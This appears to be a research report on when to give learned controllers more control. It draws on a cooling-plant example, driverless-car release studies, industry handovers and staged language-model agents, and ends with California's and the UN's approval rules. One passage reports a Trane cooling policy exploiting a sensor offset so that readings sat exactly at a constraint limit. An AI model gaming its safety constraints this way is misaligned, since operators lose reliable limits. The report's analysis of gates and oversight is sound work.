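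At the example plant, days take the place of customers. Noise of 20 units in a paired difference corresponds to a single-day noise, s, of about 14.1 units. Suppose the operators' prior for the candidate's saving is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 8 units, so the candidate is as likely to be worse as better. Then σ is about 5.7 and s ÷ σ is 2.5. If the winner will run until day 1,000, the best test has 35 pairs and takes 70 days. If it will run until day 4,000, the best test has about 75 pairs and takes about 150 days.

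The next table shows the expected result over 1,000 days if the operators choose whichever controller did better in the test. Savings are compared with keeping the legacy controller throughout.

| Pairs in the test | Chance of choosing the worse controller | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 2,454 units |
| 35 | 13% | 2,734 units |
| 60 | 10% | 2,673 units |
| 100 | 8% | 2,477 units |
| 381 | 4% | 753 units |

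The last row is a conventional test designed to detect a saving of about 2.5 units, chosen because a quarter of the differences in the prior are smaller than that. Feit and Berman chose the target for their website comparison in the same way. This test is the most accurate in the table and by far the least profitable, because it uses 762 of the 1,000 days. Feit and Berman also note that making a test too long does less harm than making it too short by the same amount. At the plant, running 25 pairs too many loses 61 units, while running 25 too few loses 280.

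These results depend on the prior. A candidate that has done well on logged data and in shadow mode probably has a better than even chance of outperforming the legacy controller. Feit and Berman show that the test should then use unequal groups, and keep only a small group on the old option if the expected gain is large. The less familiar option should also get more of the test, because there is more to learn about it. Both are reasons to give the candidate more than half the days, provided the legacy days still cover similar weather.

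Feit and Berman recommend other methods for risk-averse decision-makers and for cases where a wrong choice has severe consequences, as in clinical trials. Their formula sets only the length of the plant's gain test. Running the candidate for thirty-five days provides almost no information about overheating.

### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Delaying driverless cars can lead to more deaths. In the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared allowing the cars on sale in the United States once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

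*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates annual road deaths with and without driverless cars. The model calculates both figures from assumptions that users must supply about how safe the cars are at release and over time, how fast people adopt them, whether older ones can receive upgrades, how they affect the amount of driving, and how driving and safety would change without driverless cars.

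Kalra and Groves compared releasing autonomous vehicles early with waiting for them to improve, across 500 scenarios. In the near term, early release saved more lives in most scenarios. In the long term, waiting never reduced deaths. The death toll from waiting was about the same in the best case and more than half a million higher in the worst. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

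| | Early release | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Cars become nearly perfect (about 90% better) | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars account for 80% of miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Very little of the difference can come from the first few years. If the cars are 10% safer and drive 5% of all miles, they prevent about 0.5% of deaths, or 200 a year out of 40,000. If they are 90% safer and drive 80% of all miles, they prevent 72%, or nearly 29,000 a year. Early release saves more lives mainly because people start replacing their cars sooner, and because the cars have greatly improved by the time they are common.

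### Objections to the RAND estimate

The assumption about improvement is the easiest to challenge. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars could improve rapidly without widespread deployment, but Waymo's record counts against this. Its cars have driven 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of the roughly 3.2 trillion Americans drive each year, yet they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If developers can make cars this much safer with small fleets, a strict rule causes a shorter delay, and the largest estimates of the lives lost to it are too high. Even in the scenarios with rapid improvement, however, waiting did not save lives.

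Injury-crash rates also don't measure deaths, which are the outcome used in the model. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. At the human average Zipper cites, one death per 80 million miles, about 1.6 deaths would be expected over that distance. Two fatal crashes are far too few to show whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers, and Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

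Zipper also argues that convenient driverless cars will lead people to drive more. If the cars are 10% safer per mile, an 11% increase in driving cancels the benefit. Driving would have to increase tenfold to cancel the benefit of cars that are 90% safer, so extra driving is a serious problem for the 10% rule but a small one for much safer cars. The RAND model allows for extra travel, but users have to guess how much.

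Kalra herself warns in RAND's article that a crash could cost the industry public trust, and that the backlash could halt it, possibly causing the greatest loss of life of all. She concludes that the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Cruise shows that the danger of a backlash is real. General Motors closed the subsidiary in December 2024, the year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet.

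Based on RAND's two scenarios, early release saves more lives on average than delayed release unless the chance that it provokes a permanent ban is above 47%. This assumes that early release saves 1.1 million lives if there is no ban and none if there is one. If a backlash only postpones the cars until 2040, early release loses little or nothing. But the calculation relies on RAND's figures, and if the benefit of early release were smaller, a much lower risk of a ban would be enough to favor delay.

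Another objection concerns how harm is distributed. Even if the totals were certain, overall deaths could fall while pedestrian deaths rose. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* proposes minimum requirements, including no worse overall risk than human drivers, no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and obedience to traffic law. Good results on one can't make up for failure on another.

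This position is less opposed to early release than it sounds, because Koopman does not ask for perfection and writes that there is no reason to keep waiting once the cars meet every requirement. Waymo's figures also show no sign so far of risk moving from passengers to people outside the car. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and that the difference was greater for pedestrians and cyclists. That is about three crashes avoided per million miles, which gives an idea of the harm each month of delay causes once a fleet is this safe.

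Supporters of early release also argue that critics apply a double standard. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, head of the association of state highway safety offices, says people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* weighs this kind of argument against a comparison with drug trials, where people die of cancer while a trial runs, and finds both sides compelling. A staged rollout partly answers both, because it is a trial that benefits some people while it runs.

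RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. It states that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the report. The model's inputs are explicit, so readers can test the conclusion with their own assumptions.

### Learning from early exposure

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers might save lives overall, if the experience improved them quickly enough. By the same reasoning, deploying a learned policy slightly worse than the legacy controller might save money overall.

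Suppose the example plant's candidate initially costs 4 units a day more than the legacy controller, and improves by 0.1 units with each day of control until it saves 8 a day. Under full control, its cumulative losses peak at about 80 units after 40 days, and it recovers them after about 80 days. Over 1,000 days it saves about 7,300 units. If the operators let it act on only one day in ten, it controls the plant for only 100 of those days and saves about 100 units.

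Early exposure is worth it here only because the candidate learns. If it never improved, 1,000 days of full control would lose 4,000 units, and confirming a steady loss of 4 units a day takes 155 pairs. Operators who justify early exposure by expected learning should therefore state in advance how much improvement they expect and by when, and stop if it does not appear. The argument is much weaker when the candidate learns from accidents. A few expensive days are acceptable if they lead to a better cooling policy, but people on the road have not agreed to be injured so that later versions of a car can be safer.

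### When caution prevents a candidate from ever passing

Too little exposure can also keep a good candidate from ever taking control. Wu and colleagues describe a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the learner must explore to become good but can't explore because it might lose too much.

At the example plant, retraining can keep a candidate at 10% control for years, even if it could save 8 units a day. Suppose the candidate controls one day in ten, and the operators retrain it every 90 days and restart the count each time. Each version then gets only nine candidate days. The gain test needs 39, which would take 390 days to collect. Comparing each candidate day with nine similar legacy days reduces the requirement to 22, but those still take 220 days, so no version ever completes the test.

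Restricting the conditions in which the candidate policy may act can also prevent it from collecting the evidence needed to lift the restriction. Suppose the operators allow the candidate to act only below 25 degrees outdoors, and require 200 hours of good performance above 30 degrees before they lift the limit. The candidate can never accumulate those hours. Another year of mild weather would lengthen its record but add no evidence about how it performs in heat.

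Cautious learning algorithms can get stuck in a similar way. A policy trained with SPIBB never takes an action that the legacy controller has not taken, so next year's logs will lack that action too. The policy may look safer as its logs grow, even though the operators have learned nothing more about the alternatives.

The operators can avoid this by checking, before a stage begins, that it can produce the evidence the next gate requires. At the plant, they could keep each version for 220 days instead of 90, or give it control on one day in three, which yields 30 candidate days in 90. The test needs 29 if each candidate day is compared with two legacy days. For hot weather, they could schedule a few short trials above 30 degrees with a spare chiller running and the legacy controller ready to take over. Conservative bandit algorithms similarly use part of their accumulated surplus to try new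 options.

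## How were documented handovers in industry carried out?

Companies that hand control to a learned policy tend to publish the savings and the safeguards, but rarely the tests the policy had to pass. This is true of the best-known case, the cooling of Google's data centres.

### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using a system that recommended cooling settings, which its data-centre operators applied by hand. Gamble and Gao report that the operators learned some new practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But applying the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and the operators asked whether the system could make similar savings without that work. By August 2018 it was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres under the operators' supervision.

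The published reason for the change was therefore the operators' workload. The direct system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, and its neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. It sends the data centre the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that also meets the safety constraints. Five-minute updates amount to 288 a day, which an operator could hardly apply by hand.

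Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

| When they act | Safeguards |
|---|---|
| Before a setting reaches the equipment | The system discards actions in which it has low confidence. It checks the rest against the operators' constraints, and the local control system checks them again against its own. |
| While the policy is in control | The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication, and a monitor watches for broken constraints. |
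| When the policy loses control | The plant moves automatically to a neutral state if the policy breaks a constraint. The transfer is smooth, the old rules stand ready as a backup, and a human can override the policy at any time. |

Google also kept the policy within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range "as the technology matures", but did not say what evidence would justify this.

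Over nine months, the improvement in energy used per ton of cooling rose from 12% to about 30%. Gamble and Gao credit the increase in training data, from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. The seasons may also have contributed. Their graph runs from September 2017 to July 2018, and one operator praised the policy for learning to exploit winter conditions. Each point on the graph covers the previous twelve months. If direct control began near the start of the graph, the early points include fewer months of direct control than the later ones, and a different mix of weather.

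The baseline was the data centres' performance before AI control, and the old rules never ran during the AI-control period. The policy probably saved energy, but outsiders can't tell how much of the rise in savings from 12% to 30% came from learning.

Google never published the criteria for its gates, including how well the recommendations had to perform before direct control, the length of the trial, the required confidence and the tolerated rate of constraint violations. It also did not report how often the safeguards intervened. Google may have had strict internal criteria, but other operators can copy only its safeguards.

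Researchers disagree about whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao don't use the term, and their description would also fit predictive control, an older approach that uses a model of the plant to choose the controller's next settings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore does not count the system as reinforcement learning unless a public primary source confirms it. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe their own algorithm as reinforcement learning and say that its core is similar to that of the algorithm in Google's data centres. The answer affects how much credit reinforcement learning deserves, but not whether the handover was sound, because a gate tests a policy's behaviour regardless of how engineers trained it.

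### The Trane trials

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane, published much more about their tests. They ran their policy on two live chiller plants, one cooling several university buildings and the other serving a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The legacy controller at each was Trane's rule-based sequence of operations.

The two controllers alternated daily so that both ran under similar weather and demand. To limit carry-over, the team discarded data from the two hours after each switch. They then compared the controllers' hourly energy use within bands of similar outdoor temperature and building load, and averaged the differences, weighting each band by the time the plant spent in it. Over three months at each site, the policy saved about 9% of energy at one and 13% at the other, and kept to the comfort limits about as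 well as the legacy controller.

The policy had to satisfy 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The software could guarantee the action constraints by never proposing a forbidden setting. Sensor readings depend on what the plant does next, so the software predicted them and rejected any action for which the predicted reading plus a margin for uncertainty went over the limit.

Facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their constraints contradicted each other and left the policy with no permitted action. The team also compared the two controllers' choices and found that other constraints ruled out settings the legacy controller was already using. Trane and the managers then relaxed the constraints that were too tight.

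The legacy controller ran the plant by default, and the policy could act only after an operator had flipped a switch. The legacy controller automatically took over again if the policy broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either company could also stop the policy by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before the policy could resume control.

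The team had less than a year of the legacy controller's records, and many settings had stayed the same throughout, so the data did not show what changing them would do. Weather and load alone were enough to predict energy use quite well, so the models' predictions often did not depend on the settings. A policy that chooses settings by comparing their predicted effects cannot use such a model, but an ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem because the prediction errors looked fine.

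To detect this, the team wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, they took a moment when the chillers were set to 42°F, changed the setting by half a degree, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change they expected. They combined a few dozen such relationships into a single error score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. The score was a kind of gate, although Luo and colleagues give no pass mark. Because it rewards agreement with the engineers, it could reject a model that was right where they were wrong.

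Choosing the model's inputs more carefully solved part of the problem. For some relationships, the team also had to discard the legacy controller's records and train only on the policy's own data, even though there were about ten times as many legacy records. The policy therefore had to run the plant before it could learn some of the effects of its own settings. It produced about 300 records a day and chose an exploratory action 5% of the time.

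The savings in these trials are better supported than Google's because the legacy controller ran during the same months. Trane had also retuned that controller beforehand, so the policy was not compared with a neglected one. But the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the policy saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment was near capacity and the policy had fewer options. The savings might therefore be smaller over a full summer.

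The result also can't be attributed to a single policy, because the team retrained the model every day, fixed software faults during the trial, and used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run. They did not have time to test the system with parts removed, so nobody knows how much of the 9% or 13% came from the learned part.

Comparing hours with the same building load could introduce a bias of its own. If one controller supplies less cooling, the measured load may fall, and the analysis would then compare its hours with hours when the building needed less cooling under the other controller.

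The trials provide little evidence about rare harms. Each controller ran each plant for about 45 days, or 1,080 hours, and even if no harm occurred in that time, the result would only show that a harm happens less than once in 360 hours.

One chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor that the constraints used. The policy learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor would read 45°F, the permitted maximum. If a technician had recalibrated the chiller's sensor, however, the same setting would have broken the limit until the policy adapted.

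### Bidding, dispatch and stock control

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes several handovers in areas other than cooling. In three of the largest, the companies kept most of the old system and gave the learner one part.

| System | What the learner controlled | Guardrails | Live test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, advertising bids | A couple of dozen parameters in the existing bidding formula | Training used only logged data, and only the tuned parameters went live | Two one-week tests against the old parameters, with about 50 billion ad impressions each | Performance rose by 0.17% and 0.16% |
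| DiDi, matching drivers to passengers | Estimates of how much a driver could earn later from each location | The existing matching method still made every assignment | Two weeks in five cities, alternating every three hours | Driver income rose by 1.34% |
| Alibaba, restocking warehouses | The target stock level for each product | A standard formula subtracted stock already held or ordered, and never ordered less than zero | A pilot on a tenth of international products | Stock sat for 9.5 fewer days, and the share of days ending out of stock fell by 0.83 percentage points |

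Meta solved the coverage problem before training by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 5%, to the bids on a fraction of its traffic for two weeks. This was close to the most noise the company would accept, because it reduced performance on that traffic by about half a percent. If the fraction was a tenth, a lasting gain of 0.17% on all traffic would make up for the loss in about four days. Meta did not let half-trained policies bid, because even a slightly poor one could lose millions of dollars within hours. Its engineers used a simulator to choose which version to test live.

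Meta's first test covered 50 billion impressions, yet the 95% confidence interval for the gain only narrowly excluded zero, running from 0.05% to 0.30%. The example plant would need about 85,600 pairs of days, or 470 years, to detect a saving of 0.17% with its usual test. Gains this small are worth pursuing only for a company with very large traffic.

DiDi's results differed widely between cities. Driver income rose by 1.98% and 1.26% in the two busiest, which handled 86% of the calls, but fell by 0.74% in one of the smaller ones. The fall may be due to chance, but a gain gate based on the weighted average would have passed the policy even if it made drivers in that city permanently worse off. If each city counted equally, the average gain would be 0.58%. Switching methods every three hours may have understated the benefit, because drivers whom the policy had moved to better locations would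 still be there when the old method took over.

Alibaba's handover shows how pilot results can overstate the gains from a full rollout. The company picked the products for its July 2024 pilot by hand and cut the time that stock sat in warehouses by 9.5 days. When it extended the policy to all products in April 2025, the estimated reduction was one day for international products and two for domestic ones, with no change in how often products ran out. The later estimate used a simulation of the old policy, so the two results are not strictly comparable. But the choice of favourable products probably explains much of the difference, and a pilot on a random tenth of products would have given a better forecast. Even the smaller gain matters, because by October 2025 the policy covered more than a million product-warehouse combinations.

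According to the survey, carefully measured gains over established systems are typically about one or two percent, and nearly all the confirmed deployments come from a few very large companies. These companies would rarely publish a paper about a learned policy that failed its live test, so the average gain across all attempts is probably lower.

### Do the published gains hold against controllers in use?

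Many research papers compare a learned policy with a convenient baseline instead of the controller it would replace. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) examines the consequences for service orchestration, the task of deciding how many copies of an online service to run, where to run them and how to divide requests among them. Researchers have worked on learned controllers for this task for more than a decade, but companies do not use them at scale.

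Khilji and colleagues tested three influential learned systems in simulators. They preregistered nine predictions that each system would deteriorate more than its usual comparator under three kinds of stress: delayed readings, workloads with more extreme values, and deliberately distorted inputs. Seven of the nine predictions failed, but in several of those cases the comparator had broken down, so the result is less favourable to the learned systems than it appears.

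The clearest example is an autoscaler, a program that adds and removes copies of a service as demand changes. When readings arrived ten seconds late, the learned autoscaler beat the simple controller supplied with the simulator by 965 cost units. The simple controller kept swinging between too few copies and too many because it was reacting to old information. Khilji and colleagues also built an equivalent of the standard autoscaler from Kubernetes, the most widely used orchestration software, which ignores small deviations and looks back over five minutes before removing copies. The learned autoscaler's advantage over this controller was only 23 units, about 42 times smaller. The standard controller had lower costs in the other three conditions, including normal operation.

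Decima's developers reported that their system, which schedules data-processing jobs, achieved a 21% improvement on a real computing cluster, but their released code does not include the comparison behind that figure. Khilji and colleagues could reproduce an improvement of only 3.0% over the strongest comparator in the code. Decima also beat a stronger scheduler that they added, so it may well be a good method even though its headline result cannot be checked.

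A single score can also hide what a policy does to the equipment. The autoscaler's scoring formula gave 90% of the weight to meeting service targets and 1% to the number of changes. In normal operation, the learned system made about 1,500 changes in each test period, compared with 56 by the simple controller, but this difference barely affected the score. In a cooling plant, such frequent changes could wear out valves and compressors.

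Khilji and colleagues want future studies to:

- compare learned policies with controllers that companies actually deploy;
- fix the delays, workloads and other stresses before the test;
- report service failures, overloads, delays and the number of changes separately;
- release enough material for others to reproduce the main result;
- combine simulations with tests on physical machines.

Their own study covers three systems and uses only simulators, which leave out much of what happens on shared machines. It therefore shows that the gains are unproven, not that learned controllers are worse. The Trane and Meta tests meet the most important demand by comparing the new policy with the controller in use. Google's comparison with past performance meets it only partly. Outsiders can't repeat any of these tests because they depend on the companies' own plants and traffic.

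### Language-model agents

Companies are now giving language models control of operational tasks in similar stages. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for automated workflows that act on software projects, has four steps:

1. The workflow only writes reports.
2. It proposes changes, which people can preview.
3. It makes real changes to a disposable copy that nobody depends on.
4. It makes changes to the live project.

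GitHub calls the second step "staged" mode and the third "shadow evaluation". Previews are usually enough when the main worry is poor judgment. The disposable copy tests the process of making changes, including permissions and conflicts between changes. It also lets people inspect the state the agent's actions produce, which shadow mode in a cooling plant does not, because a chiller plant is harder to copy than a software project.

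GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the workflow makes it instead of reconstructing it from logs. It also recommends recording who made each later correction, because not every edit is reliable evidence of a mistake. GitHub gives no numerical threshold for moving from one step to the next.

In cloud operations, few published systems have reached the last step. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) audited 22 systems based on language models, using literature up to August 2026. Fourteen only advised people, six could investigate a fault but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight limits. Neither of those two had been through a controlled comparison of outcomes in live service.

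*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company T-Tech moved parts of customer support from human operators to a language model. The company first recorded operators at work, typically for a week, and trained the model to predict their next action. The model then suggested actions, which operators accepted or corrected. Steps with no effect on the customer could run automatically, but an operator had to approve critical ones, such as sending a message or closing the conversation.

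A second model, the critic, learned from the operators' answers to estimate whether a proposed action was correct. In the next stage, the system carried out critical actions that scored above a threshold and passed the others to a person, who also checked the final step of every conversation. In the last stage, some conversations could finish without the final-step check.

T-Tech set the threshold so that operators would accept a target share of the automated critical actions, for example 90%. At 90%, if a conversation needs five such actions and their errors are independent, all five would be acceptable only 59% of the time. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of correctness, since 37% of the rejections came from operators' preferences or optional steps. Operators accepted between 85% and 92% of suggestions to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of suggested messages.

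The company then ran live tests with randomly divided groups of customers:

| Comparison | Customers per group | Operator time per customer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human operators alone, against the automated system | 15,500 | 227 to 139 seconds | 39% |
| The existing chatbot and scripts, against the automated system | 77,000 | 125 to 105 seconds | 16% |
| A human check at the end, against no compulsory check | 17,000 | 188 to 150 seconds | 20% |

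(Borovkov and colleagues give the last reduction as 25%, which is the saving divided by the shorter time.)

The 16% is the fairest estimate of the gain where the chatbot was already in use, and it is much smaller than the 39% in the paper's summary. The last comparison is unusual because it measures how much operator time a single safeguard took, which was about 38 seconds per customer for the compulsory check.

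In the test against human operators, the system completed 45% of conversations without an operator. Blind reviewers found no significant difference in how correctly the two groups' problems were resolved. This is reassuring but does not show that any loss of quality is below a stated tolerance, which a risk gate would require. The paper is also unclear about how much the model may do alone. Its description of the last stage allows the system to carry out approved critical actions, but its ethics statement requires a person to approve every message.

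T-Tech's rules for taking control away are clearer than those in most of the other cases. It monitors each conversation topic separately, using measures such as customer satisfaction and the share of final steps that operators reject. If a measure crosses its limit, the system stops automating that topic and goes back to making suggestions. The company then collects new corrections, retrains both models and sets a new threshold before it tries again. Topics with too few examples stay at the suggestion stage until the company has collected enough.

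## Who decides when the public bears the risk?

Google, Meta and T-Tech each decided for themselves when a learned policy was ready for more control. A misjudgment would mostly have hurt the companies themselves, through wasted electricity, lost advertising revenue or annoyed customers. A driverless car can injure a pedestrian who never agreed to take part in a trial, so some governments require an outside authority's approval before the cars get more control.

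### The firm or an authority

The firm knows more about its policy than anyone else. It has the logs, the simulator and the engineers who know which results to distrust, and it can stop a rollout within minutes. An authority has to rely largely on what the firm sends, and it works slowly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles opened its latest draft rules on driverless vehicles for comment in April 2025 and revised them twice, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The final rules came a year after the draft.

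The main argument for an outside authority is that a firm weighs the two errors of a gate by what they cost the firm. In one of the earlier calculations for the example plant, a false pass cost 3,220 units, including a 50% chance of an overheating event costing 5,000, and a false hold cost 1,440. The operators should then promote the candidate only if the chance that it is better exceeds 69%. If the servers belonged to tenants who would bear four-fifths of the overheating damage, a false pass would cost the operators only 1,220 units. They would then promote the candidate if that chance exceeded 46%, even if they were honest and had perfect information.

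An authority tends to have the opposite bias, because the public blames it for accidents but rarely notices the benefits lost to a false hold. If it counted only a tenth of the loss from a false hold, it would wait until the chance was 96%.

Liability can correct some of the firm's bias. If the tenants could recover their losses from the operators, the threshold would return to 69%. California requires companies that test driverless cars to show they could pay $5 million in damages. Liability works better for damaged property than for deaths, and it works only if the victim can prove what went wrong.

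An authority can also hold a firm to the test the firm announced and ask how many earlier versions failed. But the authority may not be independent of the firms it regulates. SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, complained that the DMV had "accepted industry arguments" when it dropped a proposed signal on the outside of driverless cars. The signal would have shown emergency crews whether the car was driving itself and whether it would stay stopped. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin.

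### California's stages

In California, the company tests and judges its own cars, and the DMV decides whether the evidence is good enough for the next stage. The DMV announced the current rules on April 28, 2026, in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Two DMV documents, both titled *Order to Adopt*, contain the details, one for testing and the other for deployment. The table gives the main requirements for an ordinary car meant to run without a driver.

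| Stage | Self-driven miles needed first | What else the company must provide | Paid rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None on public roads | Tests in controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads, trained test drivers, proof of insurance or other cover, and a description of its safety case | No |
| Testing without a driver | 50,000 with a test driver | A record of crashes, hard braking and system failures, a link to remote staff, a plan for police and fire crews, and a description of its safety case | No |
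| Deployment | Another 50,000 without a driver | Operating data from testing, a description of its safety case, and a signed statement that it is satisfied the cars are safe | Only with a separate permit |

Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles at each step, so a driverless truck needs a million before deployment. Slow shuttles need 10,000. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the state issued its first permits to test heavy trucks in August 2026, to Aurora and Kodiak. Days earlier, the Teamsters union had sued the DMV over the truck rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, 2026).

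To charge passengers, a robotaxi company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi-like services. The commission has pilot permits for free rides and deployment permits for paid ones, and it asks applicants for driverless permits to submit a passenger safety plan. Under the DMV's rules, a DMV permit to test or deploy does not replace any other permit the company needs.

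The rules are precise about mileage and about emergencies. For example, remote staff must answer a call from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and the company must direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of being told. But no rule sets a maximum rate of crashes. For the safety of the driving itself, the company presents a safety case, which must argue that its system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. The argument must cover five areas:

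- failures of hardware and software;
- hazards that arise even when everything works as designed;
- risks particular to machine learning;
- cybersecurity;
- daily operations.

The company has to describe its evidence but need not submit all of it, because the DMV says the full evidence may be long and highly technical. The DMV also says that no single safety standard exists for these systems, so it asks companies which standards and methods they used. It may consult outside experts, and it must be satisfied that the risk is not unreasonable before it approves deployment. This flexibility suits a technology that is still changing, but it makes the decision depend on how well the DMV's staff can question a description written by the applicant.

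### What 50,000 miles can show

The California DMV took its 50,000-mile figure from the testing records of companies it had already approved, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The figure therefore reflects what earlier applicants did and is not tied to any limit on risk. The hundred-car fleet in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would cover that distance in 20 hours.

By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the rate is below about one per 16,700 miles, which is 16 times Waymo's benchmark for human drivers. A car with ten times the benchmark rate would have a 15% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash. That chance would be higher in the first stage, because the test driver prevents some crashes.

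The DMV can learn much more about frequent events from the same miles. If a car brakes hard once every 1,000 miles, it will do so about 50 times in 50,000 miles, which is enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 28%. The DMV also says that it will not rely on mileage alone and will judge each application as a whole.

California's new rules require companies to report takeovers that follow a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, instead of every disengagement. The California DMV concluded that the old reports gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The new count should depend less on how cautious the drivers are. However, it may miss takeovers in which every component worked but the policy made a bad choice, and these are probably the most useful ones to know about when the policy is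 learned.

### Which changes need a new approval

A company with a deployment permit needs new approval to enter a new area, use a new type of road, add a vehicle model, change its operating hours, lift a restriction such as one on driving in bad weather, or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For ordinary cars, it must also drive at least 25,000 more test miles and update its safety case.

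A new version of the driving software is not on this list. The company must promise to make updates that safety requires, and it validates them itself. Yet retraining can change how a car behaves on every road at once, which may be a much bigger change than adding one more neighbourhood. Leaving updates off the list makes sense, because reviewing every one would delay those that fix dangerous faults. But it also means that the public may soon be sharing the road with a different policy from the one the DMV approved.

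### Sending a company back a stage

The DMV can suspend or revoke a deployment permit, as it did with Cruise in 2023. It can also take back part of the company's permission. California DMV lists four kinds of restriction:

- fewer cars;
- fewer places, types of road or weather conditions;
- shorter hours;
- a test driver or support worker in the car.

Putting a test driver back in the car is almost a return to the first stage. The other restrictions reduce exposure while leaving the rest of the service running. These options make it easier for the DMV to act early, because it does not have to choose between doing nothing and closing a whole service.

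The California DMV normally gives a company 30 days' notice before imposing a restriction. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if it waited to finish investigating. It did so in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The company can demand a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must show that it has dealt with the problem. The rules don't specify a mileage or failure rate that it must meet, so a company can regain control with less evidence than it needed to get it.

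How early the DMV can stop a service also depends on how quickly it learns of a problem. Every quarter, companies with deployed cars report their mileage and any cars stranded in traffic. They must pass on a police officer's notice of an alleged traffic violation within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The deployment rules don't require regular reports of hard braking, although the DMV can ask about particular incidents. This gap is odd because hard braking happens often enough to reveal a change in the driving policy before anyone is hurt.

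Lawmakers have since given local authorities the power, from 2028, to fine companies up to $10,000 if their cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

### The United Nations regulation

Countries that coordinate their vehicle rules through the United Nations put even less emphasis on fixed numbers. Their vehicle forum adopted regulations for fully autonomous driving on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind.

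The first of two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, sets common conditions for approving vehicles with automated driving systems. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The treaty behind it gives countries six months from official notice to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late December 2026. The second text is a technical regulation for countries, such as the United States, that do not belong to the shared approval system.

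The technical regulation requires four things of a manufacturer, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026):

- a system for managing safety across the company;
- tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a documented safety case;
- monitoring and reporting after the vehicles enter service.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the officials who led the work told the forum that the nearly final drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the draft sets no single "bright-line performance metric".

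The UN approach reviews the company as well as the car, as California does by making companies describe their safety management in the safety case. That is useful for a policy that changes often, because a company with good procedures is more likely to catch a bad update. But an authority can check that a company has a procedure for measuring risk without learning whether the risk is low. Two countries could also disagree about the same safety case. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring and motorsport organisations, welcomed the regulations but described them as the beginning of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

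### Approving changes in advance

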